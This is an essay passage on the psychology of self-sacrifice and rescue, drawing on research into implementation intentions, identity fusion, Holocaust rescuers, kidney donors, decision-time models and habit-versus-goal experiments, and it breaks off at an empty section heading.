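The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer studies what he calls implementation intentions, plans of the form "if situation Y arises, I will do X" that settle in advance whether to act. With an ordinary goal, such as getting fitter, a person has to decide again each day whether to start. According to Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011), an if-then plan strongly links a deliberately chosen cue to a response that serves the goal, so the situation triggers the response automatically. In an experiment by Gollwitzer and Brandstätter (1997), people who had made such plans began to act immediately when the opportunity they had chosen came.

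Researchers measure the benefit of these plans with *d*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. Estimates have fallen as studies accumulated. Sheeran, Webb and Gollwitzer (2005) cite an average of 0.70 for the first 15 studies. Gollwitzer and Sheeran's 2006 meta-analysis, *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, found 0.65 across 94 tests. That would put the average planner ahead of about 74 per cent of people without a plan, if scores follow a bell curve.

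In 2024 Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer combined 642 tests of if-then plans and found an average effect size of 0.36, or 0.27 for behaviour alone, according to The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation Intentions*. One correction for bias reduced the overall figure to 0.15, which means the average person with a plan does better than about 56 per cent of people without one. If-then plans probably help, but they fall far short of making people respond every time the cue appears.

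The plan stays tied to its goal partly because of how it came about. The planner picks the response because it should bring about something they want. Its strength also seems to depend on the goal, since the 2024 review found larger effects among people who were highly motivated, as well as among those who rehearsed their plans. If the plan were only a link between a cue and a movement, like a habit, it should keep working after the motivation had gone. (Motivated people may also plan more carefully in the first place, so the comparison doesn't settle the matter.)

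A person can care about a goal and still act on a plan that no longer serves it. A woman who plans to collect her son's medicine if she passes the chemist may walk in even though her husband told her an hour ago that he had picked it up. She still wants her son to have the medicine, but seeing the chemist started the errand before she remembered that it was pointless. Someone who resolves to go in after any child who falls into the river could make the same mistake when a lifeguard is already holding the child.

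Most of the research concerns everyday aims such as attending a cancer screening or taking a supplement. *Weakness of the will* (2014), a review, reports that the plans also help people behave more generously and seem to work equally well for goals assigned by someone else. The last finding is relevant because soldiers and firefighters often prepare for emergencies with responses that other people chose for them. Still, an effect of 0.27 on ordinary behaviour gives little idea of how well a plan would work against the fear of death.

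### Commitment to a group

A person who has never planned for an emergency may still have decided whose lives matter most. In *Contemplating the Ultimate Sacrifice*, Swann, Gómez and colleagues (2014) studied identity fusion, a visceral feeling of oneness with a group. In seven experiments with students at a Spanish distance-learning university, they measured fusion with Spain by asking how much participants agreed with statements such as "I am one with my country".

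Participants then imagined a runaway train. In the switch dilemma, the train would kill five Spaniards unless the participant diverted it onto his own track. In the luring dilemma, the train was heading for the participant, who could survive by calling over five Spaniards, who would come to help without knowing that the train would kill them instead.

In a small preliminary experiment, 90 per cent of participants said that sacrificing oneself was the more moral choice. When another 622 people were asked what they would do, only 31 per cent chose to die in the switch dilemma and 50 per cent in the luring dilemma. People strongly fused with Spain chose to die more often than weakly fused people. When the researchers replaced the Spaniards in the dilemmas with foreigners, fusion with Spain made no difference. Strongly fused people also wanted to survive as much as anyone else, so their answers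 do not come from valuing their own lives less.

Swann and colleagues also had 134 people think aloud while they decided about the switch. Among those who chose to die, strongly fused people expressed distress about the victims and an almost immediate certainty that they should save them, while weakly fused people more often reasoned that five deaths are worse than one. Among those who refused, strongly fused people tended to insist that there must be another way out. Thinking aloud records thoughts as they occur, which avoids the delay between act and account that weakens the medallists' statements, but it may also change how a person decides.

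The researchers then tested the effect of time pressure by giving some participants ten seconds to answer the luring dilemma and the others no limit. With the limit, strongly fused people chose to die more often than they did without it, and weakly fused people chose to die less often. On average the limit had no significant effect, so the near-zero averages in the games for small sums could also hide opposite effects.

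The main analysis excluded 52 people who took longer than ten seconds and 100 people in the unlimited group who took less. Such exclusions are as risky here as in the cooperation experiments, but the results remained significant, though slightly weaker, when the researchers included everyone. The size of the effect is less certain. The researchers' chart shows a rise from 68 to 100 per cent among the strongly fused and a fall from 49 to 7 per cent among the weakly fused, but their regression results imply changes from the same baselines to roughly 85 and 18 per cent.

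The time limit also applied only to the luring dilemma, in which choosing to die requires no action. Hurried participants who made that choice were refusing to trick five compatriots to their deaths, which is very different from running towards danger. Time pressure might strengthen people's horror of betrayal without making them quicker to attempt a rescue. The researchers would have to repeat the test with the switch to find out.

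In the last experiment, with 1,368 participants, the train threatened either one compatriot or five. Among the weakly fused, 32 per cent chose to die to save one person and 57 per cent to save five. Among the strongly fused, 80 per cent chose to die to save one and 76 per cent to save five. Swann and colleagues conclude that strongly fused people ignore how many lives their death would save.

A person can ignore the number of lives saved and still care about the outcome. A mother who would die for one child would also die for five, so a researcher who varied only the number would find her "insensitive" to it. But she might not sacrifice herself if her death could save none of them. The foreigners experiment suggests that fused people do care who benefits. Nobody in these experiments faced a sacrifice that would fail, which would best show whether their choice depended on the result.

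Swann and colleagues acknowledge that hypothetical dilemmas are a limitation. People who say they are one with their country may just like to think they would die for it. A country of more than 40 million people is also a rough substitute for a squad of Marines who live together.

### Two men at Fishmongers' Hall

Real emergencies seldom fit one of these explanations neatly. *Situational awareness and situational heroism* analyses the accounts of Steven Gallant and Darryn Frost, who were attending a prison education event at Fishmongers' Hall, beside London Bridge, when Usman Khan began stabbing people there on 29 November 2019.

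Frost, who worked in communications at the Ministry of Justice, grew up in South Africa. After seeing the violence of apartheid and bullying at school, he trained himself to stand up to people who attack others and to "override" his "fear factor when someone else is in need". This resembles an if-then plan with a very broad cue. He said it had sometimes got him into trouble, which may mean that he doesn't always consider the likely results before he acts.

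Frost's actions in the hall were more controlled. He looked over a banister and saw a victim, Saskia Jones, falling. He had filmed that area earlier to show his girlfriend, and he remembered that there was nothing downstairs he could use to defend himself. So he went to another part of the building and took a narwhal tusk off the wall. He gave it to Gallant, who had no weapon, and ran to fetch another. Like Judd Bronson, who collected sticks before he crawled onto the ice, Frost seems to have decided quickly to go and then thought about how.

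Gallant, a prisoner attending the event with an officer, wrote in his autobiography that "Instinct took over". Like Klein's fire officers, he had a repertoire of patterns to draw on. In prison he had learned to tell when a fight was starting by the sound of officers running and their keys jangling. When screams came from the floor below, another guest made a joke, but Gallant thought it could be something serious.

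Yet Gallant's most considered resolution, made after he killed a man in 2005, was to renounce violence. On the day, his prison officer also told him to stay put. He went anyway, and he wrote that he felt compelled to use force to protect others. A fast act can carry out an earlier resolution, but it can also break one or reveal an exception that the person had never put into words.

Frost's accounts also show how hard it is to reconstruct what prompted him to act. Within about a month of the attack, he told an interviewer that he and a few others had acted when they heard noise from below. In later interviews with the researcher, in 2020 and 2023, he described what he saw and said almost nothing about sound. In 2023 he recalled that he had never noticed the alarms. If he can't be sure which cue moved him, he can hardly be sure that his old resolve connected that cue to his act. The researcher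 leaves open whether Frost consciously chose to go and look.

### Soldiers who covered grenades

Soldiers who cover a grenade with their bodies seldom live to be interviewed, so what they said beforehand matters more. On 14 April 2004, near the Syrian border, Cpl. Jason Dunham was about to search a line of vehicles when a man jumped out and attacked him. Dunham wrestled the man to the ground and saw that he had released a grenade. According to Marine Corps University's *Cpl Jason Lee Dunham*, Dunham shouted a warning and then covered the grenade with his helmet and body. He saved at least two other Marines and died eight days later.

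According to the U.S. Marine Corps, Wall Street Journal reporter Michael Phillips, who had covered the war alongside Dunham's unit, published the story on 25 May 2004. *Profiles of Valor* (2025), from the conservative website The Patriot Post, quotes his account of the conversation in the outpost. A lieutenant suggested lying face down on the grenade so that the plate in his vest might protect his organs. Dunham said, "I'll bet a Kevlar helmet would stop it." A staff sergeant told him, "No, it'll still mess you up."

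In this version the Marines were discussing how to survive, and Dunham was betting that his equipment would protect him. Later versions sound more like a plan for what he went on to do. In War History Online's account, he recommends using the helmet and then the body. *Sir, this ain't about rank. This is logistics!* reproduces a passage from a book by Jeffrey Clement in which Major Trent Gibson, Dunham's company commander, says Dunham practised the move by unfastening his helmet, throwing it down and jumping on top.

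If Gibson's story is accurate, Dunham had rehearsed a response to a specific cue, close to a textbook implementation intention. If only Phillips's version is accurate, Dunham had expressed an opinion in an idle conversation. Gibson knew Dunham and may have learned things that Phillips had not. But people who know how a story ended often remember its beginning as fitting the ending better than it did. War History Online also notes that deployed Marines commonly talk about grenades, so many of them must have had a theory, and Dunham's is remembered because he had to use it.

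The sources also differ on the act itself. NPR's *Cpl. Jason Dunham's 'Gift of Valor'* (2005) mentions the helmet but not that Dunham covered it with his body. If he trusted the helmet to stop the blast, he was taking a serious risk but hoped to live. If he then lay on top of it, he probably doubted that it would be enough, though he may still have thought that the two together gave him a chance. His own estimate of his risk of dying could have been anywhere from moderate to almost certain.

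He acted "deliberately" according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Dakota Meyer and nine others*, and "without hesitation" according to Task & Purpose. The two descriptions are compatible, since "deliberately" can simply mean "on purpose", and a fast act can be done on purpose.

The citations for two other Medals of Honor describe a choice more directly. In 2006 Ross McGinnis, a soldier in Baghdad, and Michael Monsoor, a Navy SEAL in Ramadi, each covered a grenade with his body. According to the citations, McGinnis could have leapt out of his vehicle and Monsoor could have escaped the blast, but both chose to protect the men around them. Monsoor's citation adds that he acted instantly.

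The people who wrote those citations used "chose" much as Klein and colleagues used "decision point", to describe a moment when more than one course of action was open. By that standard, a fire officer who never thought of an alternative still made a decision, and so did Monsoor. The citations are good evidence that both men had a way out, but their writers did not know whether either man considered it.

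Dunham warned the others before he covered the grenade, and McGinnis did too, according to his citation. A man who shouts a warning has understood that the grenade threatens other people, so a blind flinch is unlikely. But witnesses cannot tell us whether he considered his own life, or whether he would have moved if his comrades had already been out of range. If Dunham had made up his mind in the outpost, he had nothing left to weigh when the grenade fell, and to the Marines beside him he would have looked just like a man deciding on the spot.

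## Sacrifices made when there was time to think

Jason Dunham had only seconds once the grenade fell, but other people have had weeks or years to reconsider a sacrifice while they were making it. Their cases are a harder test of Rand's claim that stopping to think undermines a rescue. Yet many of the people who hid Jews during the Second World War, and many who have given a kidney, say they decided at once or never felt they made a decision.

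### Rescuers who say they had no choice

Samuel Oliner escaped from Bobowa, Poland, and may have been the only Jew from there to survive. According to First Things' *The Psychology of Altruism*, a peasant woman who had known his father through business helped him take on a new identity, and he learned enough catechism to pass as a Christian while working on a small farm. Another peasant family hid his cousin and the cousin's wife for three years and shared its scarce food with them.

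Oliner became a sociologist and studied people like those who had saved him. *The altruistic personality* (Oliner and Oliner, 1988) compared rescuers with people who had not helped. According to Kirkus Reviews' *The Altruistic Personality*, the Oliners interviewed 406 rescuers, 150 survivors and 126 people who had done little or nothing. Rand and Epstein had no comparison group like the 126. But some of the 126 may never have had a chance to hide anyone, so the comparison can't show how people who were asked and refused decided.

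On average, the rescuers came from close-knit families whose parents taught them a duty to help others. The catalogue description of Oliner and Oliner's book attributes many of the rescues to this childhood morality rather than to a "heroic impulse".

The political psychologist Kristen Monroe puts more weight on spontaneity. In *The Hand of Compassion* (2004), she presents interviews with five rescuers and argues that neither religion nor reason explains what they did. In her view, the way they saw themselves in relation to other people made their acts spontaneous and left them no choice. One of them, John, organised a network that took Jews to safety in Spain and Switzerland. Publishers Weekly's piece on the book quotes him as saying "There is no choice", because "when you have to do right, you do right."

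"No choice" could mean that refusing never occurred to John, or that it did and he found it intolerable. Only the first would make his decision intuitive, but his words fit the second at least as well, since a man who talks about having to do right has some idea of what doing wrong would have been. He must also have thought hard about how to get people across borders, whether or not he deliberated before he started.

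Monroe heard something very similar from people who had not helped. In an interview with Linda Mannheim for The Nation, Monroe recalled that rescuers would ask "But what else could I do?" and bystanders "But what could I do?" Both groups felt they had no choice, so that feeling can't explain why only one of them acted. The bystanders said they were alone against the Nazis, meaning that their help would have achieved nothing. *The rescuer self*, published by Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial institution, cites the psychologist Elizabeth Midlarsky, who thinks people take responsibility when they believe, rightly or wrongly, that they can change the outcome. According to the same source, the Oliners' findings support her. A rescuer who felt she had no choice may therefore have been relying on a belief about what her help would accomplish.

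### Saying yes once and living with the risk

Most rescuers of Jews did not seek out people to save, according to *Research: Rescuers during the Holocaust*, an online summary whose writer disclaims expertise. Someone, often a person they hardly knew, came to them unexpectedly, and they had minutes or even seconds to answer. *The face of the other*, a paper on Yad Vashem's website, attributes such responses to a predisposition, perhaps genetic, that makes some people respond instinctively and instantly when they see others denied the right to live.

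Instinct could explain why someone took in a Jew during the Holocaust, but it explains much less about why they continued for the next three years, when they had to find food, keep the neighbours from noticing and face the same danger every day. In eastern Europe the penalty for hiding Jews was usually death, often for the host's family as well.

Suppose a host had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being discovered each day. Over three years, or 1,095 days, his chance of being discovered would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁹⁵, or about 67 per cent. He could dismiss the risk as tiny every night and never feel that he had accepted a two-in-three chance of being caught. We therefore can't assume that he accepted the total risk when he made his quick first decision.

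He could also have changed his mind on any of those days, but his persistence may not show that his resolve survived reflection, because stopping became harder once he had started. If he turned his guests out, the police might catch them and learn who had sheltered them, and he would be sending people he now knew to their deaths. A man who would have refused a request for three years of shelter might therefore provide it after agreeing to one night.

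Rescuers often became involved in stages. The online summary repeats Mordecai Paldiel's account of a carpenter named Jonas, who at first meant to save one Jewish child. He dug underground hiding places near his home on a riverbank and tipped the soil into the river at night. When he realised that he had space for more people, he stood at road junctions looking for Jews on the run. Twelve people survived because of him. His decision to take in the child may have been intuitive, but his later choices look deliberative, and they increased his risk.

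The summary suggests that helping once also changed how people saw themselves, which made it harder to justify refusing the next request. Monroe's explanation is the reverse, that people helped because of how they already saw themselves. It is hard to tell from interviews recorded long afterwards which came first, because hiding a family for years would itself give a woman good reason to see herself as someone who could not have done otherwise.

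People who volunteered after the 2008 Wenchuan earthquake in China had days or weeks to reconsider. One interviewee in *Unraveling the personality traits of civil heroes in great disaster* recalled that the danger made nobody hesitate. Another left his wife and eight-year-old child in the mountains without a tent or food while he went to help in worse-hit areas. He knew they would be hungry and out in the rain, and he said he "chose" to put others first. A driver kept delivering supplies while aftershocks sent stones onto the road.

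The volunteers also describe careful thinking about the work itself. One sent the most powerful machines to the worst stretches of road first, and another made an aftershock alarm from a half-empty water bottle. The interviewers asked what had driven people to take part and how they had solved problems, but their published questions do not cover whether anyone had thought of leaving. They also excluded anyone who had volunteered for less than a day, which would have left out people who arrived, saw the danger and went home. The interviewers acknowledge that time and other people's accounts may have changed the volunteers' memories.

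### Kidney donors who decide before they hear the risks

Kidney donors run a far smaller risk of dying than people who enter burning cars to rescue someone, so donation isn't heroic self-sacrifice in the strict sense. But donors do undergo a medically unnecessary operation for another person's benefit, and hospitals explain the risks and make them wait. If time and information weaken people's willingness to make a sacrifice, donors should be among the people most likely to show it.

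In the 1960s the American Medical Association expected donors to reach a reasoned and unemotional decision. Fellner and Marshall (1970), two psychiatrists who interviewed donors, reported in *Kidney Donors* that only the medical team paid attention to these guidelines. They found that donors decided instantly instead of weighing risks against benefits. Their conclusion that informed consent was a "myth" drew wide attention.

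Meisel and Roth (1983), in *Toward an Informed Discussion of Informed Consent*, quote Fellner and Marshall's finding that donors "could not recall ever really having made a clear decision" but had never considered refusing. Going along with a donation differs from deciding instantly in favour of it, since a man may go along only because he cannot face telling his dying brother no. Fellner and Marshall also found that families influenced who donated, mainly by excluding some members.

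A study by Faden and Beauchamp suggests that deciding before hearing the risks isn't unique to sacrifice. They asked 284 patients how they had chosen a contraceptive. Ninety-three per cent said they had decided before receiving the information, and only 4 per cent of those changed their minds afterwards. Meisel and Roth included the study in a review of dozens of studies of consent, and thought most were too flawed for a reader to tell whether the findings were correct.

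The largest recent set of answers comes from Germany, where Suwelack, Kröncke and colleagues analysed questionnaires from 1,237 people at 32 transplant centres (*Health status of living kidney donors and attitude toward donation*, 2026). Donors typically filled them in the day before surgery, on a device that kept their answers hidden from the hospital. When asked how they had decided, 83.6 per cent said they had known immediately that they would donate, and 16.4 per cent said they had needed to think first. The table compares how long donors took to decide with how long the medical tests and preparation took.

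| | Deciding to donate | Tests and preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 88.4% | 6.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 5.9% | 23.1% |
| 6 to 12 months | 2.7% | 38.4% |
| Over 12 months | 3.0% | 32.3% |

Most donors therefore had at least half a year to change their minds, and 46 per cent thought the preparation took too long. Only three people thought it was too short.

Suwelack and colleagues also asked how difficult the decision had been, and 475 people (38.5 per cent) answered that it had not been a decision at all because they had offered spontaneously. Since 1,032 had known immediately, at least 557 people, 45 per cent of those who answered, had known immediately and still regarded what they did as a decision. Donors who had known immediately could also have mixed feelings. At least half of the donors scored above zero on an ambivalence scale developed by the sociologist Roberta Simmons.

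The question about knowing immediately doesn't specify the starting point. In *An intersectional gender analysis in kidney transplantation*, women who had given a kidney to a relative called the decision easy and clear. They had watched the illness from the beginning or for at least ten years, and one had made up her mind five years earlier. A woman like her could truthfully tell a hospital that she had known immediately, because she had decided long before anyone there asked. *Donors and Recipients of Living Kidney Donation*, a review of interview studies, describes a deliberation phase that usually comes before compatibility testing, although some donors called the decision natural. Fellner and Marshall's donors may have gone through such a phase without thinking of it as deliberation.

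Nearly all of the German donors gave to a partner, child or other relative, so a prior commitment could largely explain their decisions. People who donate to a stranger have no such tie. In *Twenty Years of Unspecified Kidney Donation*, some of them describe worrying in the months before surgery that the doctors would turn them down. One hoped to pass the tests despite mild hypertension. Another had already passed and felt stalled while so many people were waiting for a kidney. A psychologist asked a third whether the real aim was to get attention.

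Like the medallists' statements, these accounts all come from people who went through with it or were about to. Suwelack and colleagues surveyed only people whom the hospitals had accepted and who had consented, so their survey leaves out anyone who thought it over during the tests and withdrew.

### What fast rescuers and slow donors have in common

If acting fast takes a special temperament, Carnegie medallists should be more impulsive or fonder of risk than people who donate an organ after a year of tests. *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations* allows a rough comparison, because its 27 medallists, four groups of organ or marrow donors, humanitarian aid workers and 207 controls all answered the same questionnaires.

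The researchers measured impulsiveness with part of a psychopathy questionnaire and asked about risk-taking in five areas, including money, health and recreation. They also used the Cognitive Reflection Test and counted anyone with at least two right answers as more deliberative. On each measure, no more than three of the six groups differed from the controls. They concluded that neither boldness nor insensitivity to risk distinguishes altruists.

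The medallists could be among those three groups, so we learn more from this about altruists in general than about rescuers. There were also only 27 medallists, compared with 207 controls, and three of the medallists did not complete the reflection test. Even with all 27, a simple comparison has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.57 standard deviations. The study could therefore have missed a moderate difference in impulsiveness between medallists and other people.

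The differences that did appear were in selfishness. Medallists and every other group except the 12 liver donors scored higher than controls on honesty-humility, roughly a reluctance to gain at other people's expense. Medallists, kidney donors and aid workers also reported less personal distress, the tendency to become absorbed in one's own upset during an emergency. This is hard to reconcile with Vieira and Olsson's idea that a helper's own fear promotes helping, although rescuers may rate themselves as calmer after a rescue than they would have before it.

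The researchers also measured how much people would give up for others, depending on how close they were. Participants imagined a list of the 100 people closest to them and made hypothetical choices between keeping money and sharing it with a particular person on the list. The amount that someone will give up, *v*, usually follows the formula

*v* = *V*₀ / (1 + *kN*),

where *N* is the other person's place on the list, *V*₀ is the amount before any reduction for distance, and *k* shows how fast generosity falls with distance. If *V*₀ is $80 and *k* is 0.05, a participant will give up about $13 for the person in hundredth place. If *k* is 0.01, the figure is $40.

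Liver donors, both kinds of kidney donor and aid workers had reliably lower values of *k* than the controls. The medallists' estimate was also lower, but it came from only 14 people and the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33). The evidence that people who make sacrifices value distant others unusually highly is therefore stronger for those who had time to think than for those who rescued someone in an emergency.

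Even so, the personality results don't suggest that fast and slow sacrifices come from opposite kinds of people. Someone who cares unusually about other people's welfare might run to help at a burning car and, a year later, donate an organ. Deliberation would then change that person's decision only if it turned up a reason against helping that mattered more to them. Participants took the personality tests after the rescues and donations, so the experience may have shaped some of their answers. The researchers think that is unlikely, partly because members of the public who guessed at altruists' personalities got most of the traits wrong, which suggests that the altruists were not simply matching a stereotype.

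### Whether thinking weakens sacrifice

Hosts who sheltered Jews for years and donors who waited a year for surgery show that people can make sacrifices even when they have time to think. A defender of Rand can answer that these people may not have used the time to reconsider. Most of the German donors had decided at once, and Fellner and Marshall's donors never considered refusing. Perhaps they persevered because they never reconsidered their decision.

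The defender can also appeal to arithmetic. Suppose a family of five hid two people at the daily risk used above, and discovery meant death for the whole household. The family could expect to lose about 3.3 of its own members (5 × 0.67) to save at most two people. A father who worked this out would probably have refused, and it would be unfair to call him a coward. Midlarsky (2005), citing the Oliners, reports that only about half of one per cent of the population under Nazi occupation actively took part in rescue.

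In some of the consent experiments that Meisel and Roth describe, people were less willing to volunteer for research when the consent form was longer or described the discomfort more specifically. Michaels and Oetting told 150 students about different benefits of an experiment, some for the students and some for society. The benefits made no significant difference, and the students seemed to consider only risk and discomfort. Asking people to think about a danger may mainly make them think about themselves. But nobody's life depended on these volunteers, and the shorter forms also played down the risks. When other researchers added a videotape to the spoken explanation of a study, people changed their minds in both directions.

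The low rate of rescue under the Nazis is also weak evidence about how deliberation affects sacrifice. Many people were never asked to hide anyone, and *The rescuer self* notes that roundups often happened too quickly for bystanders to think or act. Others may have decided straight away that one person could do nothing.

The clearest cases against Rand are the 202 German donors who had to think before giving a kidney, and Jonas, who went out to the crossroads to find more people to hide. A defender of Rand could say that they were always going to help and that thinking only delayed them. But if we explain every thoughtful sacrifice this way, no case could ever count against his claim.

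Thinking may still make a sacrifice less likely without ruling it out. Studying kidney donation could test this. The German registry asks donors whether they knew immediately that they would donate, but only after they have consented. Hospitals could ask everyone the same question when they first enquire about donating, then record who withdraws and why. Those who decided immediately and those who deliberated might still differ in other ways, such as how ill the recipient was, but the comparison would include people who thought about it and said no.

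## Whether a fast rescue is aimed at a goal or is a reflex

A woman who dives into a river two seconds after seeing a child go under has had far less time to think about what her act is for than a kidney donor who waits a year for surgery. When rescuers like her put it down to instinct, they seem to mean that the sight of danger set off the dive as a puff of air sets off a blink. But a quick act can also have a purpose, as when a driver brakes for a child, so we can't tell from her speed whether the dive was a reflex or was aimed at saving the child. To find out, we would need to know whether she would have done something else if going in could not have helped.

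### Why a strong preference makes for a fast choice

Psychologists often model a choice between two options as a build-up of evidence. The woman on the riverbank takes in impressions that favour going in or staying out, and her brain keeps a running total, which wobbles because the impressions are noisy. The total starts at zero. If it reaches an upper bound, *a*, she goes in, and if it falls to −*a*, she stays out. The drift, *v*, is the average rate at which the total rises, and it is larger the more strongly she favours going in. The amount of noise is *s*. (These letters have nothing to do with the ones in the earlier models.)

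Goldfarb, Leonard and colleagues (2014), in *A comparative study of drift diffusion and linear ballistic accumulator models*, give the mean decision time as

(*a*/*v*) tanh(*av*/*s*²),

where tanh is a function that climbs from 0 towards 1 as the number in brackets grows. They also give the probability that noise carries the total to the wrong bound, which is 1/(1 + e^(2*av*/*s*²)). The table shows the results for *a* = *s* = 1, in arbitrary units of time.

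| Drift towards going in (*v*) | Mean decision time | Chance of staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 27% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 12% |
| 2 | 0.48 | 2% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.2% |

A woman with a drift of 3 decides almost three times as fast as a woman with a drift of 0.5, and she nearly always goes in. Both weigh the options in the same way, so we don't need a separate, intuitive system to explain why one is faster.

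In the model, a decision can also be fast for two other reasons. An emergency could make people settle for less evidence, which lowers the bounds. With a drift of 0.5, halving *a* cuts the mean time from 0.92 to 0.24 but raises the chance of staying out from 27 to 38 per cent. Or someone could start with the total already partway towards going in, perhaps because of an earlier resolve. Starting halfway to the upper bound cuts the mean time from 0.92 to 0.59 and the chance of staying out from 27 to 10 per cent.

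Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, warned against inferring intuition from speed. They asked 25 people to make 70 choices each between a selfish and a generous division of money. The selfish choices took about 2.8 seconds and the generous ones 3.1, which could be misread as evidence that selfishness is instinctive. But the participants preferred the selfish option in 64 per cent of the choices, often strongly. When the researchers compared choices in which preferences were equally strong, they found no reliable difference in time.

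Krajbich and colleagues also repeated the group game from *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed*. In the original study, people who decided faster contributed more, which Rand, Greene and Nowak took as a sign that generosity is intuitive. Krajbich's team had 175 people play the game three times, changing how much each group member received for every unit contributed.

| Received by each member per unit contributed | Average contribution | Faster half of players | Slower half of players |
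|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 14% | 38% |
| 0.5 (as in the original) | 47% | 43% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 63% | 70% | 58% |

If the fast response were simply to be generous, the faster half should have given more in every row. They gave more only when giving was cheap and did the most good. The difference in the middle row could be due to chance (p = 0.12), but it is in the opposite direction from the original result.

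Rand came to a similar view of decision times in *Fast but not intuitive, slow but not reflective* (Evans, Dillon and Rand, 2015). In the experiments, people who made intermediate choices took longer than those who were very selfish or very cooperative. People also took longer, and chose intermediate amounts more often, when the researchers made them feel more torn. Encouraging people to rely on intuition increased cooperation but did not change how torn they felt. How much people deliberate therefore seems to be separate from how conflicted they are, and decision time mostly reflects the conflict.

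Rand and Epstein had raters score Carnegie medallists' statements on a single scale from "Intuitive/Fast" to "Reasoned/Slow", so raters could not record a decision as both fast and reasoned. A medallist who wanted very much to save someone, and felt no conflict about it, would have scored close to 1, the intuitive end. Better memories or longer quotations would not fix this weakness in the ratings.

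Krajbich and colleagues did not claim that people have no bias towards helping, and they set aside experiments that put people under time pressure. In *Rethinking fast and slow*, a commentary on the article, Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues (2016) define the first of the two types of mental process as one that a stimulus triggers without the person having to do anything. On that definition, speed is at most a symptom of such a process. The model of accumulating evidence also leaves open where the drift comes from. The woman's pull towards the river might come from picturing the child alive on the bank, or from a built-in response to a child's scream.

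### Testing an act by changing what it brings

Learning theorists can test whether an animal's action is aimed at a goal or is a reflex. In 1981 Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets, then paired eating the pellets with illness so that the rats no longer wanted them. *Investigating habits* describes the logic of such experiments. If a rat presses because it expects a pellet, it should press less once it no longer wants pellets. If the lever triggers pressing as a reflex would, without any expectation of a pellet, the rat should press as much as before.

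The lever delivers no pellets during the final test, so the rat cannot learn to avoid it by getting sickening pellets when it presses. It can press less only by combining what it already knows, that the lever brings pellets and that pellets are now bad. Rats with moderate training do press less, but rats with much more training keep pressing, according to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*. Through long practice, their pressing has changed from a goal-directed act into a habit.

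Habits are harder to produce in people, at least in a laboratory. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five attempts between 2011 and 2016 to make people's responses habitual through extended training, and all five failed. In *Exploring the link between anticipatory outcome encoding in the brain* (2025), people still responded on about 10 per cent of trials in which the outcome had lost its value. But they also made errors on about 7 per cent of trials in which the outcome was still worth having, so few of the responses for the devalued outcome can have been habits.

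Other researchers had reported that many people form a habit in a single day. Their participants learned to press keys for two snacks, then ate one of the snacks until they were tired of it, and many kept pressing for it. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that these people still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They replaced the snacks with money, so that pressing for the devalued outcome lost money. Of the 107 students they analysed, 71 cut back sharply, and most of the other 36 cut back a little. Students who had trained for three days were no more habitual than those who had trained for one. The students who changed their behaviour least tended to still rate the devalued outcome as attractive, and some had misunderstood the instructions.

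Someone watching a rescue can make the same mistake as those earlier researchers. A man who keeps diving for a boy who has been under water for half an hour may not believe that the boy is dead, even if he looks as if the outcome no longer matters to him. To say that an act persists after its outcome has lost its value, we need to know what the outcome was worth to the person and what he thought he could still achieve.

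One finding in this literature supports the habit explanation. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe experiments in which people fell back on practised responses when they had to answer very quickly, although the same people pursued the outcome sensibly when they had longer to prepare. Emergencies also hurry people. But hurrying exposes only a habit that someone already has, and most medallists had never pulled anyone from a river or a fire before. If hurry makes them act without regard to the outcome, the response must be either innate or a much more general habit learned in everyday life.

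### Cached and computed values

The rats' behaviour makes sense if animals and people have two ways of judging what an action is worth. Cushman (2013), in *Action, Outcome, and Value*, takes the distinction from machine learning, where researchers build programs that learn from reward. One kind of program stores a value for each action, called a cached value, and adjusts it after every result without recording why the action was good. The other kind uses a model of its surroundings to predict what each action would lead to, and computes a value when it has to choose. Kool et al. (2018) describe the usual view in psychology that habits rely on the first method and goal-directed acts on the second.

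A frozen pond shows how they come apart. A child has fallen through the ice, and a man on the bank estimates that if he crawls out he has a 0.6 chance of saving the child and a 0.1 chance of dying. Suppose that saving the child is worth 10 to him and his own death would cost him 30. The computed value of going is

0.6 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = +3,

so he goes. On thinner ice, the chance of a rescue is 0.3 and the chance of dying is 0.4, and the value becomes 0.3 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −9. He stays on the bank and looks for a rope. Another man, who has a cached value of +3 for going out after people who fall through ice, will go in both cases, because the number doesn't change with the ice.

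Watching whether someone goes out on thin ice isn't enough to tell whether they decide like the first man or the second, because a person who computes values may also go if they care enough about the child. The table therefore adds a woman who computes values as the first man does but for whom the child's life is worth 50. It also adds a third situation, in which the ice is thick but somebody else has already pulled the child out.

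| | Computed, child's life worth 10 | Computed, child's life worth 50 | Cached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thick ice | +3 | +27 | +3 |
| Thin ice | −9 | +3 | +3 |
| Thick ice, child already safe | −3 | −3 | +3 |

The woman goes out on the thin ice just as the man with the cached value does, and a bystander could call both reckless. They differ only in the bottom row. Making a rescue more dangerous therefore tests how much the rescuer cares, while making it pointless tests whether the rescuer has a goal. The woman will also decide quickly. If drift is one-ninth of the value of going, her mean decision time on the thick ice is 0.33, compared with 0.96 for the man who values the child's life at 10.

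A cached value changes only with experience. A common rule moves the stored number a fraction of the way towards each new result. If the fraction is a tenth and each trip onto thin ice turns out at its average of −9, the cached value falls from 3 to 1.8, then to 0.72, and turns negative only after the third trip, but few people live through three such trips. Habits suit situations that recur often and do little harm when they go wrong, whereas rescues are rare and can do great harm.

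### What cached values explain about morality

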